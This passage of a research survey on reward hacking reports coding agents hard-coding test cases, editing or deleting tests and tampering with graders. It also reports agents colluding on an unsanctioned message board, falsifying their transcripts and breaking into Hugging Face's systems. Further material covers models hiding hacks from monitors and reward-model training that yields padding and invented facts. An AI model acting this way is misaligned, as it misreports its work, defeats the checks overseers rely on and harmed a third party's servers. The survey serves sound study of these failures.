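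*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a small coding agent, describes a practical version of the same protection. When a submission tried to overwrite the tests used for grading, the system overwrote them in turn.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a second kind of tampering, which affects the information that reaches the reward function. The tomato robot in the sprinkler seems to fit, since the plants are as dry as before and only the information about them is wrong. On a broad reading, hard-coding fits too, because the tests' only information about `median` is the five answers it returns. That reading would count most manipulation as tampering, so the term is probably better reserved for interference with the tests or with what the grader receives from them.

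In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". A reward function could prohibit tampering if the effects showed up in its inputs. For example, a grader could compare the test file with a saved copy and give no points if they differ. Editing the file would then be an ordinary low-scoring action.

The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts reward hacking into four levels instead of two, according to what the model exploits. Padding and flattery exploit surface features, and fabricated reasoning exploits checkers that evaluate only the final answer. At the other two levels, the model manipulates the judge or interferes with the environment, which includes rewriting tests. The survey presents these levels as stages of escalation, whereas neglect and manipulation differ in kind and either can be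 more harmful.

### Errors in the reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) classify the designer's mistake instead of the agent's behaviour. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing and in an Atari game. Five of the nine led to a fall in true reward.

Their "misweighting" means the same as it does here. A scope error measures the right quality over too small a domain. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity for a concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time. When rewarded for average speed, smaller models merged onto the highway, which slightly lowered average speed, while larger ones blocked the on-ramp like the automated cars in the earlier traffic example.

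Checking `median` with five tests is a scope error, because the tests measure the right quality on too few lists. This classification puts hard-coding close to neglect. But Pan and colleagues call the pandemic reward's neglect of political costs an ontological error, so their labels don't always match the economists'.

A more serious difficulty is that a single error in the reward can lead to both skilful play and manipulation. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger agents typically flew more skilfully and scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, which earned them a high reward without playing.

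### Variants of Goodhart's law

The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal variant, optimization goes beyond the range where the measure and the goal agreed. In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal, as with padding. In the adversarial variant, someone sets out to game the measure.

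Hard-coding fits at least three of these variants. It is extremal because passing the tests is good evidence about ordinary code but not about code written only to match them. It is causal because making the tests pass doesn't make the function correct. It can also be adversarial, because the model may be trying to beat the tests. Neglect can be causal too. Good programmers tend to write code that is both correct and readable, so test results may predict readability until somebody rewards those results. The variants explain why a correlation breaks down, but a developer can't use them to determine whether the work behind the score was real.

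*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It adds, more tentatively, that this category depends on agents while the others are statistical. The category's boundary has also moved as models have improved. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserved the category for models that actively manipulate their measure and considered this unlikely in its own experiments because the models were too weak, but coding agents now edit their tests.

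### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues' definition requires no judgement about agents. A measure and the true reward are *hackable* if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the measure but strictly lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A measure that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If only the attic earns a point, the measure is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. The same test applies when a measure misweights the rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a measure that gives a point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that measure is hackable, because cleaning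 the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

When a measure rewards manipulation, the measure and the true reward can also be either a hackable or an unhackable pair. Suppose the robot can cover its dirt sensor, an action with no true value, and the measure correctly gives one point for each of the three rooms it cleans. If covering the sensor earns half a point, it never outweighs cleaning a room. The pair is then unhackable, because a higher score with no change in true value isn't enough to make it hackable. If covering the sensor earns two points, a robot that does only that outscores one that only cleans a single room, so the pair is hackable. The definition and the cosine both give the same result when the measure and the true reward are swapped, so neither can distinguish neglect from manipulation.

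This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if it can also act at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. For example, under the measure that omits only the kitchen, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and has a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 but has a true reward of 1.5, so the measure ranks the worse policy higher. Language models choose their words probabilistically, so almost every imperfect grader is hackable under this definition. We can therefore use the definition to warn about graders, but not to classify a particular model's behaviour.

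### Whether manipulation requires intent

*The Verification Horizon* describes reward hacking as a special case of false positives, in which work passes the tests without solving the task. Ordinary false positives arise passively because the tests cover too little, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively exploits leaked information. The version of `median` that rounds to one decimal place could be either, because a model could write the same code out of habit or to save work after finding that no test contains fractions.

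Neither the economists' definition nor training depends on this difference. Everitt and colleagues define even an agent's goals by cause and effect. Under their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. The agent doesn't need to understand this, and they remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

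Something like intent still helps predict what a model will do. Suppose the developer shows both models a new test with the list 0.25, 0.5. The model that rounded out of habit will probably stop rounding, while the one that was exploiting the tests may add a line that returns 0.375 for that list and keep rounding everywhere else. The developer can observe this difference without settling what either model intended.

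### Judging the act or the outcome

The escalation study defines reward hacking by the agent's actions. A run counts if the agent hard-codes an answer or changes the test files, a criterion the author set before the analysis. Laidlaw and colleagues instead judge the outcome by whether true reward fell below that of the base policy.

Judging by the act and judging by the outcome can disagree in either direction. An agent that edits the tests but also writes a correct repair has hacked if judged by the act, even though the outcome is harmless. The traffic controller that blocks merging cars has broken no rule about its grader, but its passengers are worse off than they would be with ordinary drivers.

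*The Verification Horizon* describes a case that only an act-based rule would catch. An agent may find the original programmers' fix online and submit it. The code is correct and general, and the tests are untouched, so the answers to all three questions seem to favour the agent. The score is false only if the developer takes it as evidence that the model can debug, as she does in training, where she wants to reinforce debugging and not searching for the answer. *The Verification Horizon* therefore monitors the steps that led to the code as well as the final result.

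A developer deciding which attempts to reward needs a rule based on particular acts, because she can check for those without knowing true value. The rule will miss any trick she didn't list. Outcomes matter more when she decides whether the training as a whole was worthwhile, but to judge them she needs an independent estimate of true value.

Failed attempts show why it might be useful to classify runs by both the act and the outcome. Kim and colleagues confirmed attempted hacks in about 2 to 3 per cent of their agent's runs, and the system blocked all of them. Classifying these runs only by outcome would find no reward hacking, but a developer who moved the agent to a less protected system would need to know about the attempts.

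## What coding agents have been observed to do

Researchers have counted hacks in thousands of runs by coding agents and reported rates from zero to more than 90 per cent. Much of this variation comes from the quality of the tests, the wording of the instructions and how the researchers define a hack, so a rate means very little without those details.

### Problems with sound tests

The lowest rates come from problems that an agent can solve honestly. *EvilGenie* uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Three commercial agents had ten minutes to attempt each problem: OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows what the agents did on the 145 problems whose tests were sound.

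| Result on 145 problems | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

*EvilGenie* counts hard-coding and altered tests as reward hacking. By that definition, five of 435 submissions, or about 1 per cent, were hacks. Four of them involved hard-coding. In the fifth, Gemini edited the test script after a failed run, but its solution was correct and also passed the original script. Gemini also deleted files after the tests had passed, which changed no result. It was probably trained to tidy up its own files.

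Heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem, were much more common. Claude Code wrote 30 of the 31. Such a solution might search small inputs exhaustively and return a fixed answer for all large ones. *EvilGenie* calls this misaligned but doesn't count it as a hack, and that choice has a large effect on the rate. GPT-5, acting as judge, labelled 4.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacks, but 25.3 per cent as either hacks or heuristic solutions.

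Anthropic publishes reward hacking rates in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers coding tasks that are prone to hacking. According to *EvilGenie*, Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests in 5 per cent of cases and triggered an automatic classifier in 14 per cent, while both rates were 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear whether the classifier counted heuristic solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found 18 hacks in 789 attempts (2.3 per cent) by GPT-5 at METR's own, more complex tasks.

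All of these rates depend on how the experiments were set up. *EvilGenie* deliberately lets agents edit the test files, which makes cheating easier than in a protected system. The ten-minute limit may have reduced cheating, since an agent could run out of time before it realized that it couldn't solve the problem.

*EvilGenie* later tested more models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with a common set of tools. Overall, hacking showed no significant trend over time, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. This decline is hard to interpret because the set of problems is fixed. Newer models solve more of them without hacking, but may still hack on harder problems that the benchmark doesn't contain.

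### Problems with wrong tests

The other nine *EvilGenie* problems have defective tests. Some accept only one of several valid answers, and others include inputs that the problem statement rules out. Codex hard-coded test cases in four of its nine attempts at these problems, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Their combined rate was a third, compared with about 1 per cent on the sound problems. One more case would raise an agent's rate by 11 percentage points, but the contrast is too large to be explained by the small number of problems. On at least one of the nine, the expected output is so arbitrary that an agent can hardly pass without cheating.

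*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat when tests contradict the task description. It uses 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, with tests that a language model changed to create the contradiction. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests require different results for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions forbade editing and told them to follow the description if the two conflicted. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, so the pass rate is treated as the cheating rate.

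GPT-5's rates depend heavily on the setting. The strict instructions require the agent to stop and explain if it finds a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. The loose instructions require it only to follow the description and not change the tests, though one variant also requires it to pass them all.

| Tasks | Defect in the tests | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
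| Contest problems | One wrong answer | Strict | 2.9% |
| Contest problems | Contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |
| Contest problems | Contradictory tests | Loose | 92% |
| Real bugs | One wrong answer | Strict | 76% |
| Real bugs | Contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| Real bugs | Contradictory tests | Loose | 66% |

On contest problems, a few sentences in the prompt took one model from cheating nearly always to nearly never. The same sentences helped much less on real bugs, and they helped other models less even on contest problems. OpenAI's o3 still cheated in 33 per cent of the contest problems under the strict instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reports a comparison in which hacking rose from 80 to 95 per cent after the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended.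 The survey also cites METR's finding that hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid 2025, and Zhong and colleagues cite METR's observation of increasingly sophisticated cheating by models such as o3.

Agents with similar cheating rates cheated in different ways. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheats into four methods: editing the tests, special-casing them, interfering with how the tests compare values, and recording earlier calls to return a different result for the same input later. On tasks that combined real bugs with contradictory tests, Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of theirs. When a single test was wrong, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased it and the others mostly edited it.

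The split matters because editing a wrong test, unlike special-casing it, may correct the error. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion that really was false and explained why in a comment. *EvilGenie* objects to the benchmark on these grounds, since a developer might well want such an edit even though it violates an explicit instruction. The cheating rate on impossible tasks measures disobedience well but lost value poorly.

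Models also seem more likely to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one. With similar tools, GPT-5 cheated on almost none of the impossible contest problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5 per cent. On *EvilGenie*'s defective problems, where the required answer is often a valid one that the grader has picked arbitrarily, GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 44 per cent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 33 per cent. *EvilGenie* suggests this explanation, though the instructions in the two tests also differed.

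When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved performance on the solvable tasks, though agents could still special-case the tests. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing tests to cheat.

### A channel for reporting defects

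An agent that finds a broken test may have no approved way to respond. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and flag the task for a human. On real bugs with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tests the idea on newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models attempted *EvilGenie*'s nine defective problems five times each, for 360 runs per condition. In one condition the agent had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, in another it had a written policy against hard-coding and altering tests, and in a third it had both.

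| Condition | Runs with a hack | Hard-coding | Altered tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 50 | 35 |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 32 | 22 |
| Policy | 35 (9.7%) | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 15 |

The reporting tool reduced both kinds of hack by similar proportions, while the policy was far more effective against hard-coding. With both the tool and the policy in place, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the other two, both Gemini models, produced the remaining 19 hacks. The share of problems solved barely changed, from 50.6 to 52.5 per cent. A single sentence against hacking in the prompt, without the policy or the tool, lowered the hacking rate only to 16.9 per cent.

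The tool let agents report problems they had often already noticed. Agents mentioned a problem with the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of all 1,800 runs, but in their submitted answers in only 12 per cent. They filed 154 reports with the tool, and 153 of them identified the real defect. Only two of those runs also contained a hack.

In 70 of the 95 runs with altered tests, the agent also submitted a correct solution, according to checking programs that two language models had derived independently from the problem statements. The study still counts these runs as hacking because it judges runs by the tampering itself.

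The study included only models that had hacked in at least 8 per cent of their baseline runs, which excluded six models, so these rates don't describe frontier models in general. The baseline rate also varied from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent between problems, so a different set of nine problems could have given a very different average. The prompt that introduced the tool also contained the advice that reporting a defect is always better than gaming the tests. Some of the tool's apparent effect may come from that advice, as noted in the study.

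### Behaviour during training

The studies so far concern finished models. *The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind the Qwen models, describes how one model behaved on its training tasks, which came from real software projects. An automated review labelled behaviours that could let the model pass a task without legitimate debugging.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
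| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The labels mark suspicious behaviour, some of which may be innocent. For example, reading a project's history is often a normal part of a programmer's job. Fitting code to visible tests was labelled more than twice as often as both kinds of tampering combined.

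Attempts that involved tampering also passed less often than the average attempt, probably in part because the Qwen team had already closed some loopholes in the environment. This does not show that training discouraged tampering, because agents may tamper mainly on tasks where most attempts fail, and successful tampering on those tasks would still earn a strong reward. Retrieving the finished solution was the only behaviour clearly associated with a higher pass rate.

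The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests and monitored the agent's steps. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks resolved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share resolved cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. These figures imply that the overall score fell from about 69 to 61 per cent even though the share resolved cleanly rose by half, so a developer who looked only at the score would have rejected the better model.

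Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, deliberately induced tampering. They trained four fairly small open-weight models on documents that described the testing environment, then rewarded them on contest problems with a grader they had left open to tampering. All four learned to tamper with it. Hu and colleagues count a submission as a hack only if it contains one of three known tricks, passes the weak grader and fails a protected one. Because this definition depends on the outcome as well as the act, it excludes the harmless tampering that the escalation study counts.

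They next showed other agents code from two of these models, presented as a teammate's work. With ten examples of the trick that agents copied more often, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85 per cent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. Hu and colleagues note that the copied files look like reusable test infrastructure, so an agent could include them because its teammate had, without intending to cheat. The grader would give the same inflated score in either case.

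### How far cheating can inflate a score

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The result depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

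METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, but this ratio exaggerates how often the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the suite contains over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore far beyond the longest task, and results on a few long tasks can change the estimate enormously. The lowest estimate is also biased, because METR's usual rule treats a model that cheated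 on a task as unable to solve it, even though it might have been able to do so honestly.

METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If the grader had missed the cheating, the model would have appeared to be a dramatic advance. Neglect couldn't cause this kind of error, because it leaves the score accurate.

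METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to obtain a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra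 work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

The trouble mostly began with agents that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks. Within hours they had a general way to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They therefore worked together to make a cheat look legitimate, and some gave up their own chances of success in order to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this effort. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers.

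The agents were wrong about the scorer, which made no such check. According to the escalation study, they kept extending their intrusion for days although they could have submitted the flags they already had. The economic models usually assume that an agent knows how his actions affect the measure. Here the agents responded to a measure they had imagined, which made their manipulation far more elaborate and harmful than the real scorer required.

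The behaviour in this account looks deliberate. Besides preparing to use special-casing, the agents researched ways to tamper with the scorer and with the records it might read. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

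The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, which OpenAI's own technical report covers. According to the escalation study's summary, probing the environment beyond its permitted limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the reward reinforced it.

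### Signs of neglect in the same work

The measures used in coding leave out much valuable work. When Kim and colleagues checked the tasks on which they had trained FrogNano, they could match only 28 to 38 per cent of the requirements in the problem statements to a test used for grading. This is close to a direct measurement of K/N in Wang and Huang's model, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers. The agent had an opportunity to neglect the untested requirements, but the figure doesn't establish that it did, since an agent that fixes a bug properly will often meet several of them anyway.

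*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 7.8 per cent of all SWE-bench patches count as correct although they fail the developers' own, fuller set of tests. Some of these patches may special-case the tested inputs, but many are probably genuine repairs that cover too few inputs.

*Incident-Arena* measures more than whether an agent restores service. Each of its 20 tasks places a fault in a running business application and gives the agent an hour to repair it. The first check is whether the service recovers under continuing traffic. The second is whether the repair survives a restart, preserves protected data and stays within its permitted scope. The second check catches repairs that restore service but do damage elsewhere, for example by discarding the queue of waiting requests. Across 3,000 trials with ten combinations of model and software, the best combination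 passed both checks 64.3 per cent of the time.

In some of the remaining failures, the agent never found the fault, so not all of them can count as neglect. Fu and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the problem. In one, between 39.5 and 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In the other, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of faults, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system.

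Even these results don't show whether agents produce unsafe repairs because nobody rewarded safety or because they don't know how to make safe ones. A developer could test this by adding durability and scope to the same model's reward. If safe repairs then became common without further instruction in how to make them, the earlier failures were mostly due to the missing reward. If safe repairs stayed rare, the model probably lacked the skill.

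### What detectors find and miss

There is much more evidence of manipulation than of neglect, partly because manipulation is easier to detect. Tampering is the easiest kind to detect, because comparing the tests with a saved copy exposes it.

Special-casing takes more work to detect. *EvilGenie* ran each submission on held-out tests, and 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Only seven of these were reward hacks. Of the other seven, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code also passed the hidden tests. At least two of Claude Code's three hard-coded submissions on sound problems failed the visible tests, so a study of only passing code would have missed them.

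Language models that read the code did better in *EvilGenie*. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known cheats, though the sample contained only 12 confirmed cases. Detecting cheats gets harder as programs grow. Monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on real bugs. One agent justified its wrong behaviour as compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted the excuse.

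A grader designed to prevent tampering can still pass code that hard-codes the test cases. Hu and colleagues' protected grader blocks their three tricks, but it runs the same test cases as the weak one, so code that hard-codes those cases passes both. They report that most of the passes two of their trained models earned on the protected grader came from hard-coding, which their definition of a hack excludes. Treating the gap between the two graders as the full extent of manipulation would therefore count these submissions as honest work.

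Reading a model's reasoning helps reveal hacks, but not always. In the same experiments, two of the four trained models hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks in the reasoning that accompanied the code. Hu and colleagues, citing work by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, note that penalizing a model for what it discloses can make this concealment worse.

None of these methods would find neglect, because a correct but tangled `median` passes them all. To find it, someone has to decide which unmeasured qualities matter and then check the code for them, which is the laborious judgement that the tests were supposed to replace.

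The counts also give every hack the same weight, regardless of how much harm it did. The 70 runs in which an agent altered a defective test and still solved the problem add 70 to the total, but they did the user almost no harm. The attack on Hugging Face involved well under a tenth of the agents that OpenAI had launched, but it compromised another company's servers.

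## What training on learned reward models produces

Developers often use a learned reward model to grade a chatbot's answers on tasks such as explaining a law or recommending a novel, where there is no test file to rewrite. In the experiments below, the model in training could influence its score only through the text of its answers, so any unearned reward came from that text and not from tampering.

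### Overoptimization

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far one can optimize a language model for a high score before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then tracked the gold score as they raised the proxy score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

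The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern they called overoptimization. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, which makes the decline more gradual. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs led to better gold scores. The KL penalty, the counterpart of effort cost in Baker's model, had the same effect as stopping earlier.

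Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, quality would keep rising at half the rate of the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Later studies found the same curve in other settings, though not in all of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true reward fell from the start in some best-of-n runs, while in others it stagnated and then suddenly rose at large n.

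### Rent and the capture index

Economists use "rent" for income earned without creating matching value. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) apply the word to reward that is not matched by quality. They trained small models from two families, Qwen (1.7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama (1 billion), against a proxy reward model from each family. The Qwen proxy was more accurate when both had equal data, so they reduced its training data until both proxies picked the better of two answers about 80 per cent of the time. They measured true quality as the average score of two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters.

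They put all scores on one scale, on which 0 is the average answer before reinforcement learning and 1 is a standard deviation. The rent of an answer is its proxy score minus its gold score. The capture index is the share of the proxy gain that has no matching gold gain:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in proxy score)

Suppose training raises a model's average proxy score from 0.2 to 3.2 and its gold score from 0.2 to 2.0. The gains are 3.0 and 1.8, so the capture index is 1 − 1.8/3.0 = 0.4. If the proxy score then rises by another 0.5 and the gold score stays level, the index reaches 0.49. The index exceeds 1 only if the gold score falls below its starting value.

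After 600 training steps, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 from its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse. Their evidence is weak, because the gold score fell by only 0.067 in the one run with a looser penalty, which is within the range of the main runs.

It made little difference whether the proxy reward model came from the same model family as the policy. Proxies rated answers from their own family about 0.1 higher, but policies did not learn to exploit same-family proxies more than others.

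### Rent without a strategy

Some of this rent probably arises without any trick. The two proxies correlate with the gold score at about 0.71. If both scores were normally distributed, selecting answers with high proxy scores would raise the gold score by 0.71 for each point gained on the proxy, which gives a capture index of 0.29. With best-of-n sampling, which selects answers without training the model, the four combinations of policy and proxy had indices between 0.24 and 0.37. This rough comparison suggests that an index of 0.4 is not far above what noise in the grader would produce alone.

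Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how far selection alone can go. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has a random true quality, and the developer learns about quality only from M comparisons between pairs. If K is the allowed KL divergence, the real gain is at most about

σ√(2·min{K, log M})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. (This leaves out a factor for how many answers are relevant to a given prompt.) A small K prevents the model from concentrating on the best answers, and a small M prevents the developer from knowing which they are. Once K passes log M, further optimization brings no more real gain, although none of the answers is a trick.

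The experiments varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best gold score rose roughly with √log M, which grows by only 40 per cent over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

A plateau in quality is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. One has to examine a model's answers to find out whether it has learned worthless tricks.

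### Formatting and length

Wang, Du and colleagues looked for pairs of answers with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. A language model described the differences in 228 such pairs. Headings, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers appeared mainly in the answers with the higher proxy scores. Praise for the answer itself was rare, and no answer contained text addressed to the grader.

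To measure the effect of each habit, the researchers removed it from the trained models' answers, kept the remaining words, and scored the result again. If removing headings and bullets lowers the proxy score by 0.5 and the gold score by 0.1, formatting had raised the proxy score by 0.4 more than the gold score. This method could not isolate length, so they estimated its effect by comparing training runs that answered the same prompt at different lengths. Answers in all four combinations started at about 220 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

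| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Rent from formatting | Rent associated with length | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 22% | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 4% or less | 30% | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 8% | 14% | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 4% or less | 22% | 553 |

The shares overlap because formatted answers also tend to be long. Together, length and all the removable habits account for at most about half of the rent.

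Excess reward for formatting is best classed as misweighting, because a clear layout does help readers. A proxy can also underweight a feature. In most combinations, the proxy rewarded closing summaries less than the gold models did.

For the Qwen policies, longer answers had slightly higher gold scores, but the proxies rewarded length about three times as strongly, which is misweighting. For the Llama policies, longer answers had lower gold scores but still earned more proxy reward, which looks like padding and therefore manipulation. Wang, Du and colleagues offer the same explanation as a conjecture, since their length estimates are correlations.

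In each of three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting also became more common when developers trained on preferences, then stayed level in the next stage, which rewarded checkable answers.

### Facts that the reward models cannot check

Neither proxy can look anything up. To test the effect of this, Wang, Du and colleagues asked each model 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as invented laws, studies, novels and towns. An honest reply to a question about an invented law is that the model can't verify it. In the table, a wrong answer is any reply that is neither correct nor a non-answer.

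| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Invents details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 49% | 83% |
| Qwen with the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen with the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 12% | 17% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 44% | 95% |
| Llama with the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
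| Llama with the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 0% | 30% |

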